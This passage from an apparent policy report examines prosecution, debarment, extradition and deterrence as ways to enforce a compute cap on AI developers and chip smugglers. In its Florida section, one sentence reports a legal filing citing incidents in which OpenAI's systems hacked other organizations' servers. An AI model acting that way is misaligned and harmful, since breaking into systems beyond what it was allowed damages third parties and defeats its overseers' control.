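Florida has made the clearest attempt to apply criminal law to a frontier developer itself. In April 2026 the state's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, opened an investigation into OpenAI over possible harm to children and the suspected use of ChatGPT by the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI promised to cooperate and said it trained ChatGPT to respond safely, according to CBS News' *Florida launches investigation into ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, over alleged risks to minors*. Later that month Uthmeier added a criminal investigation, as FOX 13 Tampa Bay's *Florida launches criminal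 investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* reports.

Florida Attorney General Uthmeier has since been more visibly active in the civil courts, suing OpenAI on 1 June and asking a judge in late September for an emergency order restricting ChatGPT in Florida. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that the request also cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems had hacked other organizations' servers. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) still described criminal charges only as possible.

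Uthmeier has also proposed a law that would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots take part in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). This suggests he doubts whether existing law is enough. The proposal is aimed at corporations, so it might do little to expose executives to prison.

### Whether the prosecutions have reduced smuggling

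The best-known estimates of chip smuggling predate most of the arrests. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At about $31,000 a chip, 140,000 chips would cost roughly $4.3 billion. The $50 million of chips that Hsu got to China would be about 1% of that.

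The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's chips had reached China in three months, despite tighter American rules. These figures suggest a large trade, but they don't show whether it shrank after prosecutors began charging people. The growing number of cases doesn't show this either, because prosecutors often take years to bring charges. For example, Zheng, Kelly and English allegedly began planning in May 2023 and gave up by February 2024, two years before their arrest became public.

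In the Super Micro case, Sun helped stage the dummy servers in December 2025, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. By then the government had announced the charges against Geng and Yang and against Raymond's group. The earlier arrests evidently did not persuade Sun to come forward, although they may have discouraged other people from starting to smuggle. He was already deeply involved, and a confession would have exposed him to prison.

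Ding's case is similarly weak evidence that prosecution deters engineers. He began his uploads in May 2022, less than two years after Levandowski's sentence and 16 months after the pardon. But engineers who considered stealing secrets and decided against it do not appear in court records.

The government also weakened its own message. On 8 December 2025, the day the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. Hsu had smuggled H200s and the less powerful H100s. In their version of the announcement, the Houston prosecutors described exports of both chips to China as "strictly prohibited".

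Hsu's conduct remained illegal under the new policy, because sellers still needed a licence and a later change in the rules does not normally excuse an earlier offence. But the policy made the crime look less serious, which could influence a judge or jury, and gave other traders reason to hope that a ban might not last. It also makes deterrence harder to measure. If Chinese companies can buy H200s legally, smugglers will earn less from them, so a fall in smuggling might result more from the new policy than from fear of prison.

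A compute cap would have the same weakness if a government prosecuted one developer for exceeding it while giving another an exemption. Executives might then spend more effort seeking exemptions than complying.

However, the smugglers' persistence is a poor guide to how the head of a frontier developer would respond to the threat of prison. Hsu ran his business from a vacant office suite with a fake address and had little to lose besides his freedom. A developer's chief executive would also risk her career and perhaps a fortune in shares, and she could not easily move a very large training run to another site when inspectors arrived.

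## Bans, debarment and other personal penalties short of prison

Debarment excludes a person or firm from an industry, from government contracts or from regulated transactions. It can end an executive's career without a trial. The officials who order it usually need less proof than a prosecutor does, and they rarely have to convince a jury. Debarment also works by incapacitation, which means removing a person's ability to offend again. For example, a manager barred from approving training runs cannot approve a second illegal one, even if the threat of a ban did not deter her from the first.

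### The main kinds of ban

American and British authorities already impose several bans that could serve as templates for AI. In the table, "more likely than not" refers to the ordinary civil standard of proof.

| Ban | Who imposes it | What they must find | Length | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer-and-director bar (US) | A federal judge or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Securities fraud, more likely than not, and unfitness to serve | Any period, including life | Federal appeals court |
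| Director disqualification (UK) | A court, or the Insolvency Service if the director agrees | Unfitness, more likely than not, or a crime connected with a company | Up to 15 years | Higher court |
| Drug-industry debarment (US) | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Usually a conviction connected with drug approval or regulation | Permanent for many felonies, otherwise up to 5 years | Agency hearing, then federal appeals court |
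| Health-programme exclusion (US) | The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | Usually a conviction | Normally 3 years for a misdemeanour, but adjustable | Administrative judge, appeals board, then federal court |
| Contract debarment (US) | Any federal agency | A conviction or, more likely than not, serious misconduct | Usually up to 3 years | Objection to the agency, then federal court |
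| Export denial order (US) | The Commerce Department | A conviction, a violation or an imminent violation | Up to 10 years after a conviction; usually 180 days, renewable, for a temporary order | Within the department, with limited court review |
| Nuclear work ban (US) | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Deliberate misconduct, more likely than not | Set case by case | NRC hearing board, the commission, then federal appeals court |

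The drug-industry and health-programme bans usually follow a conviction, so they add to a prosecution instead of replacing it. According to an HHS appeal decision, an excluded person cannot use an appeal against the exclusion to reopen the criminal case.

Most of these bans are poorly suited to enforcing a compute cap. An SEC bar applies only to companies that report to the SEC, and a barred executive could still work at one as a researcher. British disqualification also covers managing private companies, and violating it carries up to two years in prison, but a disqualified person could still work as an engineer. An export denial order would keep someone out of chip exports but would not stop her from training a model domestically.

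### The Purdue executives

A ban can be much harsher than the sentence, as it was for three Purdue executives who pleaded guilty in 2007 without admitting that they knew of any fraud. Purdue's staff had marketed the painkiller OxyContin as less addictive than its rivals. Each executive received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $5,000 fine. HHS then excluded them from federal health programmes for 20 years. Those programmes do not pay for anything an excluded person supplies, so it is very hard for a drug company to employ one.

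The executives appealed within the department, which cut the exclusion to 15 years because they had helped the authorities combat OxyContin abuse. Its appeals board cut it to 12 because it found no evidence in the record that the mislabelled drug had harmed patients. In the D.C. Circuit's *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012), two of the three judges held that HHS could exclude the men because their crime was factually related to fraud. A different two-judge majority sent the case back because HHS had not justified the length of the exclusion. The longest exclusion the board had previously approved under the same provision was four years. Holland & Knight's *D.C. Circuit Invalidates Lengthy Exclusion* (2012) describes the decision as confirming that agencies have wide but not unlimited discretion.

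The executives also argued that a career-ending penalty should not follow from a crime that required no guilty mind. The court replied that exclusion was not a criminal punishment and that the government could refuse to deal with officers who had failed to prevent a fraud against it. Judge Williams, who thought HHS had read its powers too loosely, pointed out that the men had spent their lives acquiring industry-specific skills. He seems right about the penalty's effect on them, even if it was not legally a criminal punishment.

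### The nuclear industry's rule

The NRC's deliberate-misconduct rule is a closer model because it can apply to ordinary engineers and does not require a conviction. The agency adopted the rule in August 1991, according to one of its later rulemaking notices. Before then, it dealt with misconduct by unlicensed staff mainly by penalizing the plant's owner or ordering the owner to remove them. The NRC had complained that its existing measures "only indirectly reach an individual".

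eCFR's *Deliberate misconduct* gives the current text, section 50.5 of title 10 of the federal regulations. It covers employees of nuclear licensees, and also contractors, suppliers and consultants who knowingly provide related goods or services. They may not engage in deliberate misconduct that puts a licensee in violation, or would have done so if nobody had detected it. They also may not deliberately submit information that they know to be materially incomplete or inaccurate, whether to the NRC or to the licensee itself.

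"Deliberate misconduct" includes an intentional act that the person knows will cause a violation or break her employer's own procedures. Suppose Frank's company had required him to add up a model's computation before approving another job. If he knowingly skipped that step and the run went over the cap, a similar AI rule would cover him even though he never knew the total. It would also cover the staff who gave Carol a false figure.

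The NRC used the rule after workers at Ohio's Davis-Besse plant discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's lid. It immediately barred Prasoon Goyal, a senior engineer (NRC, 2006), and Steven Moffitt, the technical services director (NRC, 2006), from licensed work. In a smaller case in 2012, the NRC used a parallel rule to ban James Chaisson for three years, about three times the length of Linwei Ding's prison sentence. Chaisson had stored a radiographic device at a site he knew did not meet the requirements (NRC, *In the Matter of James Chaisson*).

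### How quick and certain a ban is

If a tribunal thinks it 60% likely that Beth knew her run was illegal, it can ban her, but a jury with the same doubts should acquit. A ban can also come years before a conviction, and it need not prevent a prosecution. Elizabeth Holmes, who founded the blood-testing company Theranos, agreed in March 2018 to a ten-year bar from running public companies. A jury did not convict her of fraud until January 2022, and she entered prison in May 2023. The Supreme Court held in *Hudson v. United States* (1997) that the government could prosecute bankers whom a regulator had already fined and banned.

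The lower standard does not guarantee that a ban will survive a challenge. In January 2006 the NRC banned David Geisen, an engineering manager at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, for five years. A jury convicted him in 2007 of deceiving the agency about the plant's inspections, but in 2009 the NRC's own hearing board lifted the ban because it was not convinced that he had known the statements were false. The judge had allowed the jury to convict him on the basis of wilful blindness, whereas the board required actual knowledge. An immediate ban lets the government act quickly, but Geisen's had been in force for more than three and a half years by the time he overturned it.

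In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a defendant is entitled to a jury trial when the SEC seeks a civil fine for fraud. A ban without a fine is probably less likely to require a jury, because its official purpose is to protect the public, but a court might still require one if the regulator plainly meant to punish.

Bans also depend on an agency's willingness to seek them. Debevoise (2026) counts 119 officer-and-director bars in the SEC's 2025 financial year, down from 124. Separate SEC proceedings to bar or suspend people from the securities industry after a conviction or court order fell from 162 in 2023 to 47 in 2026, according to Bracewell's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus* (2026). The SEC says this is because it has turned to fraud cases, which often take two years or more to show results (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026).

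The SEC calls individual accountability "one of the Commission's most effective deterrents", according to The Legal 500's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). It charged at least one person in two-thirds of its new standalone cases that year, compared with one-third of the Justice Department settlements that Garrett studied. This comparison makes the SEC look better than it should, because many of its cases involve individuals acting without a large company behind them.

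### Taking back pay

The Purdue executives' fines were tiny compared with the roughly $34.5 million in pay that the sentencing court made them give up. Clawback, the recovery of pay someone has already received, usually takes place outside the criminal courts. If misconduct forces a public company to correct its accounts, section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires its chief executive and finance chief to return any bonuses, other incentive pay and profits from selling company shares that they received in the 12 months after the false report. The SEC can sue to enforce this, and appeals courts have applied it to executives who had done nothing wrong themselves.

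Stock-exchange rules that took effect in 2023 require a listed company that corrects an accounting error to recover executives' excess incentive pay from the previous three years, even if nobody was at fault. The company may not indemnify the executives for the loss, so this penalty avoids one of the main weaknesses of personal fines. However, the rules apply only to accounting errors, and a training run over a compute cap would not be one.

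A version for AI would have to cover shares as well as bonuses. Even taking back the whole $28 million that the executive in the earlier OpenAI illustration gained on her shares would not deter her, because with a 30% chance of detection, her expected gain would still be $19.6 million. The penalty would also have to take away something more, such as her right to do the job.

### How scarce the leaders are

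A ban from frontier training might hurt an AI researcher more than a similar ban would hurt an accountant, because so few employers do comparable work. Companies might also struggle to replace the researcher. The notes to MIRI's draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website quote an estimate by David Luan, who then led Amazon's research lab for artificial general intelligence.

In *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race* (Heath, 2025), Luan told The Verge he thought that "probably sub-150" people in the world could be trusted with a huge amount of computing power to build a frontier model. Perhaps another 500 would be extremely valuable to a project led by some of those 150.

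This is Luan's guess, and he said the answer depended on how strict one wanted to be. He was also explaining why companies paid such people so much. The guess is more than a year old. Luan left Amazon in February 2026, before the company closed the lab, according to The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab*.

The scarcity might not last. Luan told Heath in the same interview that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier, so a three-year ban might last about as long as a talented newcomer needs to become a replacement. The ban would still hurt the researcher, whose knowledge would be out of date when she returned, but it might only delay a company determined to break the cap.

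How much a ban deters also depends on what the person could earn elsewhere. If a research leader makes $5 million a year at a frontier developer and could make $1 million in another job, a three-year ban would cost her $12 million, or $3.6 million on average if the chance of detection were 30%. That could easily outweigh a bonus for finishing a training run on time, but not a $28 million gain in the value of her shares. A ban would therefore probably deter salaried managers better than founders.

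### A register of people who can approve large runs

If every large training job needed a named person's signature before it could start, as suggested after Frank's case, a regulator could keep a register of the people allowed to sign. Applicants would have to show that they understood the counting rules.

Reactor operators hold personal licences, and the NRC can act against them for breaking its requirements without proving deliberate misconduct. An AI regulator could likewise suspend Frank for failing to check the ledger, even if he was only careless. Unregistered engineers and cloud-company staff would face a ban only for deliberate misconduct, such as renaming a model to hide its earlier training.

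If the regulator had good evidence of a breach, it could suspend an approver immediately. An independent tribunal would then have to decide within 90 days whether she had more likely than not broken the rules. It might ban her for up to a year for carelessness, or for three to ten years for a deliberate breach, and she could appeal to the courts. Anyone who defied a ban would commit a crime, as would an employer who knowingly helped.

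American courts would probably accept a short suspension before a hearing. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld the suspension of a bank president who could get a decision within about 90 days. But a grand jury had already indicted him, so an AI regulator acting without an indictment would need strong evidence of its own. *Friedman* would help the regulator less, because the government there only refused to spend its own money on the executives' services, while an AI ban would stop a private company from employing someone for private work.

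Secret evidence would be another problem, because proof of a breach might include a developer's trade secrets or foreign intelligence. Judge Williams cited *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), in which an aeronautical engineer lost his defence-industry job because of statements by people he could not question. The Supreme Court ruled for him because neither Congress nor the President had clearly authorized that procedure. The tribunal could hear secret evidence in private, but the approver or a security-cleared lawyer would need to see it.

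A register could also drive away people who make AI safer. A safety researcher might refuse to sign for a run if an honest counting mistake could bar her from working for a year, leaving the job to someone less careful. A ban on all AI work could remove the people who best understood a model's dangers. It would be better to ban offenders only from approving or directing large runs and let them keep testing models for faults. British courts can already make a similar exception by allowing a disqualified director to help manage a named company under conditions.

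The narrower ban would be easier to evade, because someone officially employed to test a model could tell her colleagues how to train it. The regulator could require her to work in a separate team without access to the training system, but it would have to inspect the team to check that she complied.

Unlike a prisoner, a banned researcher could move to a country outside the agreement. If only about 150 people can do her job, a government there might pay a great deal to hire her, and it could use a published register to find her. She would still need enough chips for a large training run, so the ban would work much better if the agreement also kept those chips out of the country.

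## Reaching people in other countries

A researcher who moved abroad to escape a ban would also be hard to prosecute. To put her on trial, a government would need a law that applied to what she did, a country willing to arrest her and a court there willing to hand her over.

### Whose law applies

A state can generally apply its criminal law to conduct on its own territory and to its own citizens anywhere. Some states also claim jurisdiction over foreigners whose conduct abroad has substantial effects at home, though other states often dispute such claims.

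Suppose Alice, an American, approves her illegal run from California, but the chips are in a Gulf state that has not joined the agreement. The United States could prosecute her because she gave the order on American soil. If she gave it from Dubai, prosecutors would have to rely on her nationality. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, so the law would need a clause covering citizens abroad. China could claim jurisdiction only on the basis of the run's effects in China, and a run that exceeds the cap without harming anyone may not have had any yet.

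### Arrest and extradition

Police cannot lawfully arrest someone in another country without that country's consent. Their government therefore asks the country to arrest the suspect and extradite her, which means handing her over for trial. A judge usually checks the request against a treaty, and a minister makes the final decision.

Most extradition treaties require dual criminality, meaning the conduct must be a crime in both countries. If Canada had no compute cap, a Canadian judge would probably refuse to extradite someone whose only offence was exceeding the American cap.

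Many countries also refuse to extradite their own citizens. The United States charged Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018, but Germany's constitution bars the country from extraditing Germans outside the European Union, except to international courts. The FBI could arrest Oliver Schmidt, who was also German, at Miami airport because he had gone to Florida on holiday.

The United States extradites its own citizens. In 2021 it sent Michael Taylor and his son Peter to Japan for helping Carlos Ghosn, the former head of Nissan, escape trial there. Ghosn remained in Lebanon, which does not extradite its citizens.

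### The arrest of Meng Wanzhou

China does not extradite its citizens and has no extradition treaty with the United States. Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, therefore had reason to feel safe there, but she lost that protection when she travelled abroad.

The case arose from a meeting in Hong Kong in August 2013. Reuters had reported that Skycom, a company with close ties to Huawei, had offered to sell embargoed American computer equipment in Iran. At the meeting, Meng gave an executive of the British bank HSBC a PowerPoint presentation that described Skycom as a business partner. In fact Huawei controlled Skycom, as she admitted in the statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*. The case was connected to the United States because about $100 million of Skycom's dollar transactions through HSBC had cleared there, according to the U.S.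 Department of Justice's *Huawei CFO Wanzhou Meng Admits to Misleading Global Financial Institution*.

American prosecutors obtained a sealed indictment against Meng for bank and wire fraud in August 2018. Canadian authorities arrested her at Vancouver airport on 1 December while she was travelling from Hong Kong to Mexico. She faced up to 30 years in prison, according to WorldECR's *Meng loses first hurdle of extradition case on ‘double-criminality’ argument*.

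Meng Wanzhou's lawyers argued that Canada had no comparable sanctions on Iran, so the same lie to a bank in Canada could not have caused it a loss. Lim (2020), in *Canadian Judge Dismisses Meng Wanzhou's Application to End Extradition Hearings*, explains that this argument failed because fraud is a crime in both countries, and in Canada it requires only a risk of loss. The judge, Heather Holmes, held that she could consider the American sanctions as background, because they explained why the lie had put HSBC at risk.

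Her reasoning suggests that it may be easier to extradite someone for lying than for breaching the cap. If Alice deceived a cloud company about her run and exposed it to American penalties, a Canadian court might treat that as fraud even if Canada had no cap. A false declaration to an American regulator would be harder to treat as fraud, because the regulator would not risk losing money.

Nine days after Meng's arrest, China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. *Huawei's Meng Wanzhou Released to China After Entering into Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2022) describes how China charged them with espionage and sentenced Spavor to eleven years, while Meng lived under house arrest in her Vancouver mansion. President Trump had suggested he might drop her case in return for a trade deal, which helped her lawyers argue that the case was political.

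On 24 September 2021, a month before the Canadian judge was due to rule on extradition, Meng reached a deal with the Justice Department. She pleaded not guilty but accepted the statement of facts. Prosecutors withdrew the extradition request and agreed to drop the charges four years after her arrest if she kept to the terms. Meng flew home, and China immediately released Kovrig and Spavor. It also let two American siblings go home after preventing them from leaving since 2018. The Biden administration denied that the releases were part of an exchange, though The Korea Times calls them a prisoner swap.

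Prosecutors did get admissions they could use against Huawei. At the company's trial in 2026, they told the jury that its leaders had committed crimes. But the conviction may not hurt the company much. Huawei has kept growing through years of sanctions, as Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, points out in *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial* (Ganglani, 2026).

Canada faced most of China's retaliation over the Meng case, although the charges were American. A country that arrested the head of a leading Chinese AI company for the United States would have to expect similar retaliation. Other governments may have concluded that it is safer to let such a person change planes than to arrest them.

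### France, Telegram and X

France has pursued the heads of two technology platforms, but only one of them came to France. Pavel Durov, the Russian-born founder of the messaging service Telegram, holds French and Emirati passports. French police arrested him on 24 August 2024 at Le Bourget airport, near Paris, so France did not need to request his extradition.

French investigating judges placed Durov under formal investigation, a stage at which they have identified a suspect but not yet decided whether to send him for trial. They suspect him of complicity in crimes committed by Telegram's users, because the company allegedly did too little to moderate content and refused to help investigators. In 2024, the Paris prosecutor announced that the most serious offence carried a maximum of ten years in prison.

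France lifted Pavel Durov's travel restrictions in November 2025, according to Point.md's *Pavel Durov a fost din nou audiat la Paris în dosarul din 2024* (2026). The judges questioned him for a fourth time on 8 July 2026, for more than six hours. His lawyers say that nearly two years of investigation have produced no evidence for the accusations, and they have filed challenges in France and before European courts.

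Blick's *Le patron de Telegram interrogé durant six heures à Paris* reports that the French judicial authorities have seen better cooperation from Telegram since the arrest. Telegram says this is because the authorities have started addressing their requests correctly. If the authorities are right, arresting one person changed a company's behaviour without a conviction, though each side has an interest in its own version.

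The second case concerns Elon Musk, whose social network X carries posts by the AI chatbot Grok. French police searched X's Paris office with the European police agency Europol on 3 February 2026, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). The investigation covers suspected abuse of algorithms, sexual deepfakes made by Grok and complicity in distributing child sexual abuse images. Musk has called it politically motivated.

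Musk ignored a summons to appear for questioning on 20 April. On 7 May the Paris prosecutor asked investigating judges to place him under formal investigation, along with X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including Grok's developer, xAI. If he stays away again, the judges can issue a warrant with the same legal effect as formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). They had apparently not placed him under formal investigation by late August, when Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling for it in a forthcoming book (Noude, *Elon Musk*, 2026).

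If the judges ordered Musk's arrest, other EU countries could detain him under a European arrest warrant, so visiting Tesla's factory near Berlin would be risky. The United States would be much less likely to help. Distributing child sexual abuse images is a crime there too, but adjusting a social network's algorithm generally isn't.

### Extradite or prosecute

Treaties against terrorism and torture are meant to prevent suspects from finding refuge in any country. Under the 1984 Convention against Torture, a state that finds a suspected torturer on its territory must either extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors. This applies even if he is a foreigner and the alleged crime took place elsewhere. The prosecutors don't have to charge him, but they must make that decision as they would in any other serious case.

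Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad, fled to Senegal in 1990. Belgium sought his extradition, and in 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that the UN Convention against Torture required Senegal to prosecute him without further delay if it did not extradite him. A special court in Senegal convicted him in 2016, 26 years after he fled, and sentenced him to life in prison.

Such a clause in an AI agreement would require each member to create the same offence, so suspects could no longer use the dual criminality argument that Meng tried. The agreement could also serve as the legal basis for extradition between countries without an extradition treaty, such as the United States and China. If China then refused to hand over a Chinese executive, it would have to consider prosecuting her itself.

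Negotiators would have to include the clause deliberately. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which Druzin and colleagues describe as the first legally binding treaty on the technology's risks, has no such clause. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lacks one, although it requires its members to pass criminal laws.

The weakness is that a state may prosecute only for show. After the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland, Libya refused to surrender two suspects and said it would handle the case itself, as a treaty on aviation crimes appeared to allow. Britain and the United States didn't trust Libya to do so because they suspected its government of ordering the attack. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions, and Libya handed the men over in 1999. The Council could not put the same pressure on China or the United States, because either could veto the sanctions.

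### The duty under Resolution 1540

The Security Council can also require countries to pass laws even if they have not joined a treaty. In 2004 it adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or helping others to do so. Members must enforce these laws and set criminal or civil penalties for breaking the related export controls.

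A similar resolution on AI could require countries outside the agreement to ban private training runs above the cap. An executive could then no longer avoid the cap by moving her project to a country that had not signed. The United States and China would both have to let the resolution pass, but they would presumably do so if they had made the agreement themselves.

Resolution 1540 does not set sentences or require extradition, and it excludes people acting under a state's lawful authority, so a government could shield a laboratory by running it. The Security Council adopted the resolution after the discovery that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. Pakistan kept him under house arrest for five years but never let foreign investigators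 question him.

### What the International Criminal Court could do

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, none of which covers training an AI model. If someone used an AI system to massacre civilians, the court might try the person responsible, but it has no jurisdiction over companies.

Member states of the International Criminal Court could add an AI offence, such as the one MIRI's footnote suggests. Without consensus, the amendment would need a two-thirds majority, and it would bind only the members that then ratified it. For existing crimes, the court can try anyone who offends on a member's territory, even if their own country never joined. But when members added new war crimes in 2010, they recorded their understanding that citizens of non-member states would be exempt. If they did the same for AI, the court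 could not try an American who broke the cap in London.

The table shows how several countries with large AI industries or data centres treat the court and extradition.

| Country | ICC member | Extradites its own citizens |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Yes |
| China | No | No |
| United Arab Emirates | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | Generally only within the EU |
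| Germany | Yes | Only within the EU or to international courts |
| Japan | Yes | Only under some treaties |

The Security Council can refer crimes in non-member states to the ICC, but American and Chinese vetoes would again protect both countries. The court also has no police. It issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in March 2023, and he stayed away from a summit in South Africa, a member state, that August. A year later he visited Mongolia, also a member, which did not arrest him.

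### When a government is behind the breach

None of these mechanisms works well against a government that wants the illegal run to happen. It can refuse extradition, decline to prosecute and withhold evidence. Its senior leaders would also have immunity abroad. In 2002 the International Court of Justice ruled that Belgium could not issue an arrest warrant for the Congo's serving foreign minister, even for alleged war crimes.

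Lower-ranking officials can generally claim immunity only for official acts, and courts do not always accept the claim for espionage. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, travelled to Belgium in 2018 to get secrets from a GE Aviation engineer. Belgian police arrested him and Belgium extradited him to the United States, where a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. He returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024. An engineer at a state-run AI laboratory might also risk arrest and extradition, but only if she left the country.

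Researchers could also move before anyone charged them. When the German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020, its chief executive, Markus Braun, surrendered to the police, but its chief operating officer, Jan Marsalek, fled and is believed to be in Moscow. British prosecutors later said that he had directed a spy ring for Russia. A government that wanted an AI researcher's skills would have at least as much reason to protect her.

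A country can discourage such moves by applying its rules to its citizens abroad. In October 2022 the United States began requiring Americans anywhere in the world to obtain a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China. ASML, a Dutch company that makes chip-manufacturing machines, promptly told its American staff to stop serving customers there. Those employees probably wanted to keep their passports and be able to go home. The rule would be less likely to deter someone prepared to give up both.

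### What a fugitive still loses

People whom no court can reach may still face consequences. An arrest warrant makes foreign travel dangerous, and governments can freeze a suspect's assets without convicting her. A sanctioned researcher could lose access to foreign bank accounts, conferences, and future jobs at foreign companies.

These penalties can be considerable. After the United States sanctioned Carrie Lam, then Hong Kong's leader, in August 2020, she said she kept piles of cash at home because she had no bank account. But she stayed in office for almost two more years and kept the policies that had led to the sanctions. The same penalties might matter more to a young researcher who hopes to work in California than to a politician whose career depends on Beijing.

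The threat also has less effect on people who already cannot travel freely. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. They reportedly feared, among other things, that the Americans might detain an executive as a bargaining chip, as China believed they had done with Meng. A researcher who follows that advice has already given up much of the freedom to travel that she could lose under a foreign warrant, and sanctions might tie her more closely to the government that asked her to break the cap.

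## What research shows about prison as a deterrent for executives

Personal penalties such as arrest warrants, bans and prison terms can deter only people who take them into account. There is moderate evidence that they deter some managers. Research goes against the idea that long sentences deter better than a high chance of getting caught, although most of that evidence comes from street crime. The most important question for AI rules is whether personal penalties deter managers better than fines on the company do. It is also the least tested, because hardly any research has compared prison directly with corporate fines.

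### Longer sentences or a better chance of getting caught

In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviews evidence suggesting that catching more offenders deters crime better than imprisoning fewer of them for longer. Imprisoning five offenders in ten for one year would therefore probably deter more crime than imprisoning one in ten for five years. A simple calculation of costs and benefits would treat the two policies as equal, because the average punishment per offence is six months in prison under both.

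Nagin considers five studies of imprisonment convincing. In a randomized trial, people who owed court fines became much more willing to pay when they faced imminent and almost certain jail time, even if it was short. In California, where a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison, people with two such convictions had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one. The other three studies found no deterrent effect. One looked at longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, and two looked at young people reaching the age at which adult courts could try them. In one of those two, the young men knew that their risk of jail had risen, but there was no convincing sign that they offended less.

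Nagin infers that each extra year in prison deters less than the one before. If the same is true of executives, a likely one-year sentence for breaking a compute cap might deter far better than no prison term, but raising the maximum from 10 years to the 20 in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act might add very little deterrence.

The chance that an offender goes to prison is the chance that she is caught, multiplied by the chances that she is then charged, convicted and sentenced to prison. Doubling any one of these would double the overall chance. But Nagin points out that almost all the evidence concerns the chance of getting caught. It therefore supports monitoring chips and hiring inspectors better than it supports ordering prosecutors to charge more of the people who are caught.

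People who are arrested can also lose their jobs, reputations and friends before a court hears the case, which may be why arrest deters so well. These losses depend more on getting caught than on the length of the sentence.

Other reviewers broadly agree. Durlauf and Nagin find little evidence that harsher punishment strongly deters crime, but substantial evidence that more certain punishment does. Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. Punishment would be slow in complex corporate cases such as Volkswagen's, which would weaken deterrence. Nagin is less sure about the effect of speed, which few researchers have measured.

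Most of this research concerns street policing, but executives do not commit fraud where patrols can see it. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robberies rose sharply but fraud rose less. For an AI training run, the nearest equivalent to a visible police officer might be an inspector in the data centre or a meter on the chips.

### What managers say they would do

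Researchers cannot ask managers to commit crimes, so they often use vignettes, short stories about a manager who breaks the law. They vary details such as the risk of discovery and ask readers how likely they would be to do the same.

In 1996 the criminologists Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson published a study of this kind with about a hundred business students and executives. The stories covered four crimes, including price-fixing and bribery. Both legal penalties and informal ones, such as losing other people's respect, affected what people said they would do. But the threats worked mainly on people with weak moral objections to the crime. For those with strong objections, what they stood to gain or lose hardly mattered.

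Deterrence often looks weak in studies that average everyone together, possibly because most people would obey the rules whatever the penalty. Suppose that 90 of 100 managers would refuse to exceed a compute cap whatever the penalty, and that the threat of prison stops five of the other ten. The threat would halve breaches while changing the behavior of only five of the 100 managers.

*Why Managers Fail to Do the Right Thing* (Smith, Simpson and Huang, 2007), a later vignette study of American managers, found less support for legal threats as a deterrent. The threat of legal action had no direct effect on whether managers said they would offend. They cared more about whether the act was wrong and what would happen if others connected them with it, even without a legal penalty. The legal threat worked indirectly, by influencing those two judgements. Obedience to authority also mattered. A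 criminal penalty might therefore persuade an engineer that exceeding the cap was seriously wrong, while an order from her boss could push her the other way.

The main weakness of these studies is that they measure intentions. Someone filling in a questionnaire has time to think about prison and may want to appear honest. She also has no deadline to meet and no shares that will rise in value if she breaks the rule.

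### A test in Australian nursing homes

Braithwaite and Makkai measured compliance itself in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991). Between 1988 and 1990 they interviewed the heads of 410 Australian nursing homes shortly after inspectors had rated each home against 31 new standards. The homes were small, with about forty staff on average, and their directors usually had the final say, so threats to the person in charge should have been especially likely to work there.

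The directors estimated how likely the government was to discover breaches, how likely each penalty was and how badly it would hurt. On average, they thought there was a 76% chance that the federal government would find out if a home kept failing six standards, and a 42% chance that it would cut off all its funding if the home still did not fix the problems.

Yet directors who expected penalties to be more likely or harsher did not run more compliant nursing homes. The only fairly consistent link was between compliance and how likely directors thought the state government, which had its own rules, was to detect breaches. That correlation was only about 0.1, so it accounted for about 1% of the variation in compliance. Braithwaite and Makkai also grouped the standards by how much they cost to meet and looked for other deterrent effects. Five of 174 results were statistically significant, fewer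 than the nine or so expected by chance.

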